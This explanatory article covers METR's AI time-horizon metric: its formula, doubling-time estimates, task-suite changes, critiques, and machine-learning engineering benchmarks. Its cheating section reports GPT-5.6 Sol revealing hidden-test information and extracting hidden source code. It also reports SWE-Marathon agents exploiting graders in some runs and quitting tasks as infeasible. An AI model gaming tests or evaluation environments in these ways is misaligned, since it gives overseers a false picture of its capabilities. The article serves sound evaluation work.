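Model A passes the one-minute task as often as it fails the 1,024-minute task, and the other tasks pair up in the same way. Because of this symmetry, the curve crosses 50% halfway between 16 and 64 minutes on the logarithmic scale, so Model A's horizon is 32 minutes. The best-fitting b is 0.73. With these values, the formula predicts success rates of 97%, 90%, 68%, 32%, 10% and 3% on the six tasks, close to the actual rates of 100%, 88%, 63%, 38%, 13% and 0%.

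The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Model A's 80% horizon is about 9 minutes, less than a third of its 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The trend line comes from a second fit, in which each model is a single point:

log₂ h = α + β × release date

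The doubling time is 1/β. Suppose models A, B and C came out a year apart, and the base-2 logarithms of their horizons in minutes are 5.0, 7.1 and 9.0. The best-fit line rises by 2.0 a year, so β is two doublings a year and the doubling time is six months.

Kwa and colleagues did this with frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 and estimated 207 days. To see how much that estimate might vary by chance, they recalculated it 10,000 times using a hierarchical bootstrap. Each time, they drew new random samples from their data, first of task families, then of tasks within each family, then of runs on each task. The middle 95% of the results gave their confidence interval. The interval reflects chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not errors in the human times, which they treated as exact.

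### Why a horizon can keep doubling

The pass rate rises from 50% for model A to 67% for model B and 81% for model C, and it can't rise much further. The horizon roughly quadruples from each model to the next and could keep doing so, because task length has no upper limit.

The formula also connects METR's straight line with the S-shaped curves of ordinary benchmarks. If log₂ h rises by 1/D a year, where D is the doubling time in years, and b is the same for every model, then the log-odds of success on tasks of any fixed length rise by b/D a year. Success therefore follows the logistic curve from the first section, with k = b/D. With b at 0.73 and D at half a year, k is 1.46, and success on one-hour tasks rises from 10% to 90% in three years. A benchmark made only of one-hour tasks would saturate soon afterwards, even though the horizon was still doubling every six months.

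METR's test has a ceiling in practice, because someone has to create the longer tasks. If a hypothetical model D passed all 48 attempts, the curve would never cross 50% and the data would set no upper limit on its horizon. A very capable model that fails only a few tasks comes close to this, and its estimate depends heavily on those few tasks. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little data for setting an upper bound. Since May 2026, METR's results page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite METR was using at the time.

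When difficulty is measured in human working time, some doublings can be harder for AI systems than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

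### The series, and two changes of tasks

METR replaced its task suite in January 2026 and changed it again in November. The January version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

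The change mattered because the same model can have quite a different horizon on a different suite. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times on the new ones. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It switched to new testing software at the same time, but attributes only a small part of the change to that.

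The table below combines several sets of measurements. METR didn't retest models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the values for GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 are from its earlier tests. The confidence intervals are METR's. The value for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and the value for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from a press report on the November update.

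| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Interval | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | | 2025 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | January 2026 |
| o3 | 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | January 2026 |
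| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | January 2026, corrected fit |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | roughly 16 hours | | January 2026, corrected fit |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | | November 2026 |

The "corrected fit" includes METR's 3 March 2026 fix for a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. METR published the figures for GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in January, before the correction.

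The horizon grew about 6,400-fold in the six and a half years from GPT-2 to GPT-5. No proposed error in the suite is large enough to account for that growth. Differences between neighbouring rows are much less certain. For example, the intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap heavily. Because both models attempted the same tasks, though, the overlap overstates the uncertainty about which is better.

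### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR must build much longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November.

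Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, says that the new suite includes tasks with far longer estimated human times than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. It also says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. (The update includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse.)

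According to figures from the news site The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, rounded and reported without confidence intervals, so they deserve less weight than the January estimates.

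GPT-6 Astra came out about 13 months after GPT-5, and its horizon of a 40-hour week is about 11 times GPT-5's 214 minutes. That is 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, which agrees with the earlier series. The close match is partly luck, since the two horizons come from different suites.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between METR's January estimates of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. Faisal doesn't say which period the new figure covers, so it doesn't show that progress has sped up or slowed down. The original paper gave a doubling time of nearly seven months. Both news reports instead compare the new figure with an "original" doubling time of about four months, which matches the later estimate for models since 2023.

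The human times are the greatest weakness of the new horizons because, according to Faisal, most of the times in the new suite are estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing such long tasks is slow and expensive, since several professionals would have to spend a week each on one task and some would fail.

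METR timed people on most of the short tasks but estimated the times for most of the long ones, so errors in the estimates would mainly affect the newest models and could change the slope of the trend line. With METR's estimates, the doubling time between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is 3.7 months. It would be 5.2 months if the work-week tasks took 20 hours, and 2.9 months if they took 80.

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. On the reported figures, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027, more than a year before mid-2028.

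### What the number does not mean

The hours in a time horizon are the hours people need to complete a task, which serve as a measure of its difficulty. METR's results page lists several misreadings of the time horizon, the most common being that it measures how long an AI system can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

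A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon on the old suite. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who repeatedly gave it one kind of two-hour job might therefore find that it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

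METR measures how long a task takes someone new to the project. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since the people it timed had never seen the code before. Someone who works on a project every day is much faster. Kwa and colleagues tested this with a small set of changes to METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. At those ratios, GPT-5's 214 minutes correspond to 12 to 43 minutes of a maintainer's work.

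The choice of whose working time to measure can affect the trend in the horizon as well as its level. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who knows the project. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. They suspect that the estimates were too low, especially for the easier fixes, which would make the early models' horizons too short and later growth appear too fast.

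A set of short, independent tasks doesn't count as one long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people or copies of a model could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers what they have already tried can understand.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job that fills an eight-hour day. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions, no colleagues or customers, and a result that a program can score. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it noted that the best agents could not reliably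 work as remote executive assistants, a relatively low-skill job done entirely on a computer.

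## How much the doubling time depends on the analyst's choices

METR's data give a doubling time of 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on whether the trend line starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. An analyst also has to decide which tasks to include, how to score a model that cheats, what curve to fit and what success rate to require. Some of these choices change the doubling time a lot, while others multiply every model's horizon by a similar factor and so hardly affect the doubling time.

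### The start date

The table shows what each of the three doubling times implies for later models. All three forecasts start from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes.

| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Horizon in September 2026 | Date of a one-month (167-hour) horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | September 2027 |
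| 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | February 2027 |

The line from 2024 came closest to the roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but that figure is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks.

A later start gives a shorter doubling time on METR's old suite too, which suggests that growth sped up. The strength of this evidence depends on the suite. According to METR (2026), the doubling time on the old suite is 196 days for the whole period (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and 165 days since 2023 (129 to 211). These intervals overlap heavily. On the new suite, the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate. An analyst who picks the start date after seeing the data may also pick a stretch that is steep by chance, and a shorter stretch contains fewer models.

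One plausible cause of a speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Those horizons also grew exponentially, but doubled only about once a year overall, and every 246 to 387 days in individual subject areas. The tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much reasoning has contributed.

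In a January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its publication, or one doubling every three and a half months. He still put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, which would have produced only 2.6-fold growth over that period. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, close to METR's own 131. Analysts who choose the same start date and use METR's horizons therefore agree closely, but their agreement doesn't test whether the horizons are accurate.

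### A few long tasks

The newest horizons depend on very few tasks. Most of the progress in 2025 was in horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Running a model several times on the same task adds less information than independent runs would. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

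METR's new suite has about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as the old one. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite and is 2.3 times the estimate on the new one. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide again, from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 12 hours in February 2026 implies a doubling time of 138 days. Using 5 hours instead gives 165 days, and using 66 hours gives 104. A line fitted to all the models would change less, because it also depends on the other models' estimates.

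METR (2026) tested how the estimate for Opus 4.6 changes under other reasonable choices. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the horizon falls from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the drop comes from a few RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

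Estimates of how long tasks take humans add further uncertainty. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimating a task's time can put it among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge this effect, METR added noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times without noise. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Removing the public tasks as well lowered it to 5 hours 20 minutes.

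That last figure is less than half of the original estimate. At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference equals about five months of progress. The correction for noise hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it would lower both the latest value and the estimated rate of recent growth.

METR's March 2026 correction had a similar effect. The mistaken penalty had made every fitted curve too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. This made the trend line steeper. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at the same doubling time.

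### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

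| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | |

Counting these runs as failures can underrate the model, since it might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

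The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Progress seems to have stalled under METR's usual rule, which gives Sol a slightly shorter horizon than Opus 4.6 had in February, but it seems to have sped up sharply if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

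METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If newer models cheat more, the usual rule lowers the latest points the most, and the doubling time comes out longer than it would if no model cheated.

### What "ten times longer" means

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the formula with a flexible curve f:

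ln(p/(1−p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for AI and is the same for all models. It may bend but never go down, so a longer task can't count as easier than a shorter one. If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line. The fitted f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

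Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.7 outside the flat stretch but by only 0.1 inside it. A tenfold increase in the horizon is 3.3 doublings.

| Horizon rises from | Gain in log-odds needed | Success on the longer tasks rises from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 0.33 | 42% to 50% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 2.3 | 9% to 50% |

The difference between a 30-minute horizon and a 3-minute horizon is a poor indication of how much better one model is than the other.

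To check that the curve wasn't fitting noise, the two statisticians divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curve predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For some of these models, the curve gives a horizon outside METR's confidence interval. For most individual models, though, the improvement in prediction was too uncertain to establish, so the evidence comes from pooling the models.

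Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute the exponential growth. They also plotted ability, α, without converting it into time. After rescaling, α matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line formula averages over the flat stretch, so its horizons work well as a scale of ability even where they are poor estimates of task length. On this reading, the straight line on METR's chart shows steady growth in ability. The length of task that models can complete would have grown less evenly, with a jump as models passed through the flat stretch.

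They also see no reason why f should stay straight for tasks longer than those in the suite. In other kinds of work, human effort may be a poor predictor of whether a model succeeds. Kwa reports that when OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with the models' success. The price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

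### Exponential, hyperbolic or S-shaped

The analyst also chooses the shape of the trend over time. The main faster-growing alternative to an exponential is a hyperbola. In its simplest form, h = A/(T − t), the horizon h grows without limit as the date t approaches T. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so from one year before T, the next three doublings take six months, three months and six weeks.

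METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data on models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used data up to November 2025, left out the oldest models, and found the exponential only slightly ahead of the hyperbola. A standard comparison that penalizes extra parameters gave them weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The result also depended on which models were included.

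Whether growth is modeled as exponential or faster than exponential makes little difference for past data but a large difference for forecasts. Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for faster-than-exponential growth eventually, since an AI that could do everything people can would have an unlimited horizon. But he warns that there is little data on how fast the doubling time will shrink. In the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI timelines, changing only this rate moves the arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

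METR rejects the S-curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that small changes in the data give very different ceilings. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, which later models exceeded, matched their data better than METR's exponential did. Their mean squared errors correspond to a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential. Measuring errors in minutes favours a curve that follows the latest models. A miss of 18 minutes is about a tenth of the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in their data, but several times the horizon of GPT-4. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model.

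A fit is more convincing if it predicts results for models that were not used to make it. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour in February 2025, METR's original 207-day doubling time gives 3.2 hours for February 2026. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. The original exponential was therefore too slow, though it set no upper limit that new models could exceed. Ge and colleagues' version with two S-curves is harder to test so far, because it places the steepest point of the reasoning curve in June 2026.

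### The success threshold

On METR's old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two figures determine b, the steepness in METR's formula. At a success rate of 80%, the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so

1.39 = b × log₂(289/27) = b × 3.42

which gives b = 0.41. At 95%, the log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The task must then be 2.94/0.41 = 7.2 halvings shorter than 289 minutes, which gives a 95% horizon of about 2 minutes. This figure is an extrapolation along the fitted curve, not a measurement.

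The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes from METR's fit.

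| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The mismatch is evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than a single rate would. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 3,000 minutes. Overall success then falls to 80% at about 22 minutes and to 50% at about 150 minutes. With a single half-life of 150 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 48 minutes.

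*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the same two curves on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. Both curves gave much the same ranking of models and horizons of a similar size. The choice of curve may therefore matter little for ranking models, but much more for estimating reliability.

METR also tried a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. It allows the failure rate to change during a task, and it predicted unseen tasks about as well as METR's own curve. For the two Opus 4.5 figures, it takes the form

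p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^0.48)

and gives a 95% horizon of about one minute instead of two. Two points can't show which curve is right.

Measuring very high reliability directly would take a far better benchmark. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

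The threshold has less effect on the doubling time. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon times 2^(−1.39/b). If b is the same for all models, this factor is constant and both horizons double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends for both horizons.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened from a factor of four to six in the original paper to more than ten for Opus 4.5 and about ten for Opus 4.6. The shape of METR's curve may be part of the reason. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the model had fewer failures.

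### Is 50% too low a bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address generative AI's main weakness, its unreliability. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart by outgrowing METR's tasks. Marcus called this a red herring, since the same tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement at a threshold of 80% or 95%. He also notes that there is no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether horizons at those thresholds would keep growing.

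Kwa agrees with part of this. He writes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, because errors have serious consequences or people can't easily check the result. A doubled horizon also doesn't mean twice as much automation, because even if an AI needs help half as often, its failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

One reply to Marcus is that people fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's records of human attempts. A curve fitted to those records gives people a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task and, when extended, about 3% on a one-month task. By this standard, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours is more reliable on 16-hour tasks than the people METR timed.

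The post proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people timed on the tasks. For GPT-5 it was 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If the trend is fitted with a hyperbola instead of an exponential, models would overtake the timed people at every task length by September 2026, or by April 2027 if people could in fact complete 80% of 16-hour tasks.

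These forecasts rest on weak human data. METR plays down its human success rates because participants had little incentive to finish the long tasks, and Kwa says that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Nobody tested people on tasks lasting weeks or months, so the 3% is an extrapolation. The comparison is still a good reason not to assume that an engineer would succeed every time. It doesn't answer Marcus's objection for work that needs 99% success, because people and models may both be too unreliable for that work.

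### The people METR timed

Every horizon also depends on METR's figures for how long the tasks take people, and Witkin considers these figures the worst flaw in METR's work. He calculates that METR had about three successful human attempts per task in HCAST, its main collection of tasks. METR recruited most of the people through its employees' professional networks, and many attempted several tasks. He thinks this group is too small and biased to represent software engineers as a whole.

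He also objects that METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so that slower work earned more. But he also describes bonuses, one of which rewarded speed. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person received their full hourly rate times that average. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, these bonuses are $150 and $300. Someone who worked slowly for an extra hour would earn $75 but could lose the $300. The pay may still have lengthened some times, because a person with no hope of being fastest had a reason to take longer.

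Witkin's other concern is contamination. He matched groups of tasks to their public descriptions and estimated that about a third of the HCAST tasks METR used had public solutions. METR's count for the newer suite is lower, at 28 of 157 tasks. When METR removed all public tasks from that suite, the 50% horizons of most models changed by only 5 to 10%, though Opus 4.6's dropped sharply. Public solutions therefore seem to explain little of the long-run trend.

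In his January post responding to METR's critics, Kwa concedes a good deal about the level of the horizons. He accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed, and that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make the human times about 25% longer. He writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

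But he defends the slope, because the tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths. If every human time were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, so only errors that vary with task length matter. Suppose the times are accurate for the shortest tasks but increasingly overestimated for longer ones, up to a factor of four for the longest. Even then, the doubling time would rise only from 196 days to about 231.

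Errors in the longest tasks affect the doubling time more when it is measured over a shorter period. If such errors had doubled the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 without affecting older models, correcting them would remove one doubling from the series. That would lengthen the doubling time by 8% if it is measured from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, a span of about 13 doublings, and by 18% if it is measured from GPT-4, a span of only 6.5. Kwa passes on a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that systematic errors in the untimed long tasks could have distorted the apparent speed-up in 2025.

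Witkin's critique therefore counts more against the claim that a model has a five-hour horizon than against the claim that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. A comment on his article at Transformer suggests a test that could settle part of the dispute. Witkin would write down how much faster he expects differently paid people to be, and METR or another group would then time a new sample.

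### Projects of 40 to 400 hours

METR's original forecast concerned tasks that take about a month, far longer than any METR had tested. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check, using 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Examples include building a compiler for the programming language C and building a working copy of the chat program Slack. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and ran each five times on every task. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

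For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a steepness of 0.41, METR's formula predicts success rates of 33% on 40-hour tasks and 11% on 400-hour tasks. So a result below 30% doesn't contradict the horizons METR published in early 2026. With the same horizon but a single constant failure rate, the model would succeed on 10% of 40-hour tasks and almost never on tasks of 100 hours or more.

The comparison is loose, partly because the human times are estimates and METR's results page listed no horizon for GPT-5.5. Desai and colleagues gave the agents only 2 to 10 hours per task, and many failures came from agents stopping too early, declaring the task infeasible or checking their own work poorly. Agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of the runs. The benchmark is also small. If an agent always passes or always fails a given task, running it five times instead of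 once adds no information, so a score of 30% on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

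## Machine-learning engineering tests: medals, replications and speed-ups

To calculate its time horizon, METR counts every run as a pass or a failure. Tests of machine-learning engineering, the work of building and training AI models, often give other kinds of results, such as medals, marks on a scoring sheet, speed-ups or sums of money. Exponential growth means something different for each. These tests matter for forecasts because AI systems that do this work well could speed up the development of their successors.

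### Medals on MLE-bench

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Organisers supply data and set a prediction problem, such as estimating how quickly an mRNA vaccine degrades, and the site ranks teams by how well their models do on unseen data. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past competitions into a test for AI agents. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under 2 hours for 22 of them, in 2 to 10 hours for 38, and in more than 10 hours for 15, not counting the time to train models.

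An agent normally has 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the computation in training. It must train a model and submit the model's predictions. A program then works out where those predictions would have ranked among the human teams' entries. The top 10% earn at least a bronze medal in a competition with 1,000 or more teams, and the top 40% do in one with fewer than 250. The benchmark score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. A perfect score would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

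In the first tests, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts with AIDE, a harness made for Kaggle competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses, which tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes.

Medals are only a rough comparison between agents and humans. o1-preview earned gold in 9.4% of attempts, more than silver and bronze together (7.5%), probably in part because agents can use newer methods than the original teams had. At least two of the competitions date from 2013, and an agent with modern methods may beat everyone who entered them. Medals also don't measure how much better one submission is than another. In some competitions, the median and top scores are so close that a tiny gain in accuracy takes an agent from no medal to gold, while in others an agent can improve a lot without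 winning a medal.

Chan and colleagues found that giving o1-preview eight attempts at each competition instead of one raised its chance of winning at least one medal from 16.9% to 34.1%. If each attempt had a 16.9% chance in every competition, eight attempts would have raised it to 1 − 0.831⁸, or 77%. The model evidently had good chances in some competitions and almost none in most of the others.

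The leaderboard on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page has 26 entries, the latest from February 2026. These three were records when they appeared, and all come from 24-hour runs:

| Date | Harness | Main model | Medal rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% | −1.58 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% | −0.77 |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 0.46 |

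The medal rate nearly doubled in each interval, and an exponential with a doubling time of about eight months fits all three points almost perfectly. That curve would have passed 100% by the end of June 2026. The entries in between don't follow the curve. In early October 2025 the record was 39.6%, but the curve gives 47%. Progress was slower than the curve over the summer and much faster in the last three months of the year.

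Better harnesses account for part of that late rise. Famou-Agent scored 43.6% in October 2025, and its second version scored 59.6% eleven weeks later with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gain of 0.65 in log-odds is almost a third of the total gain since 2024. Running time also matters, as PiEvolve scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24. R&D-Agent comes closest to a series with a fixed harness. It scored 22.4% with o1-preview, 30.2% with o3 and GPT-4.1 together, and 35.1% with GPT-5, although the GPT-5 run had only 12 hours.

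The highest score on the leaderboard, 77.8%, belongs to Disarray, a system that combines four models. OpenAI marks it as having used leaked answers. In one competition, a data field reveals the outcome that the agent is supposed to predict. Four competitions on OpenAI's list of known faults have such leaks, which together could add at most 5.3 points to a score. The mark depends on what the submitting team discloses, so an unmarked entry may still have used leaked answers. OpenAI has postponed the repairs until a second version of the benchmark because they would invalidate the existing entries. Scores on that version won't continue the current series.

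Some developers also report results on a small part of the benchmark. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, or six medals in seven competitions, with one run each. All seven are among the 22 easiest. With so few tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, and the figure doesn't belong on a chart with scores from the full benchmark.

### Replicating research papers

In *PaperBench* (2025), an agent has to reproduce a piece of AI research from scratch. No single number can show whether a replication succeeded, so the benchmark grades each attempt against a detailed rubric that the original paper's authors helped to check. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes the rubric as a tree. A language model judges whether each criterion at the tips of the branches is met, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the parts below it.

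Suppose writing the code carries half the weight for a paper, while running the experiments and matching the published results carry a quarter each. An agent that meets 80% of the coding criteria and nothing else scores 40% without reproducing any result. PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant, grades only the code and never runs it, so the same work would score 80% there. A rise from 40% to 80% on a chart could therefore mean better agents or just a switch to Code-Dev.

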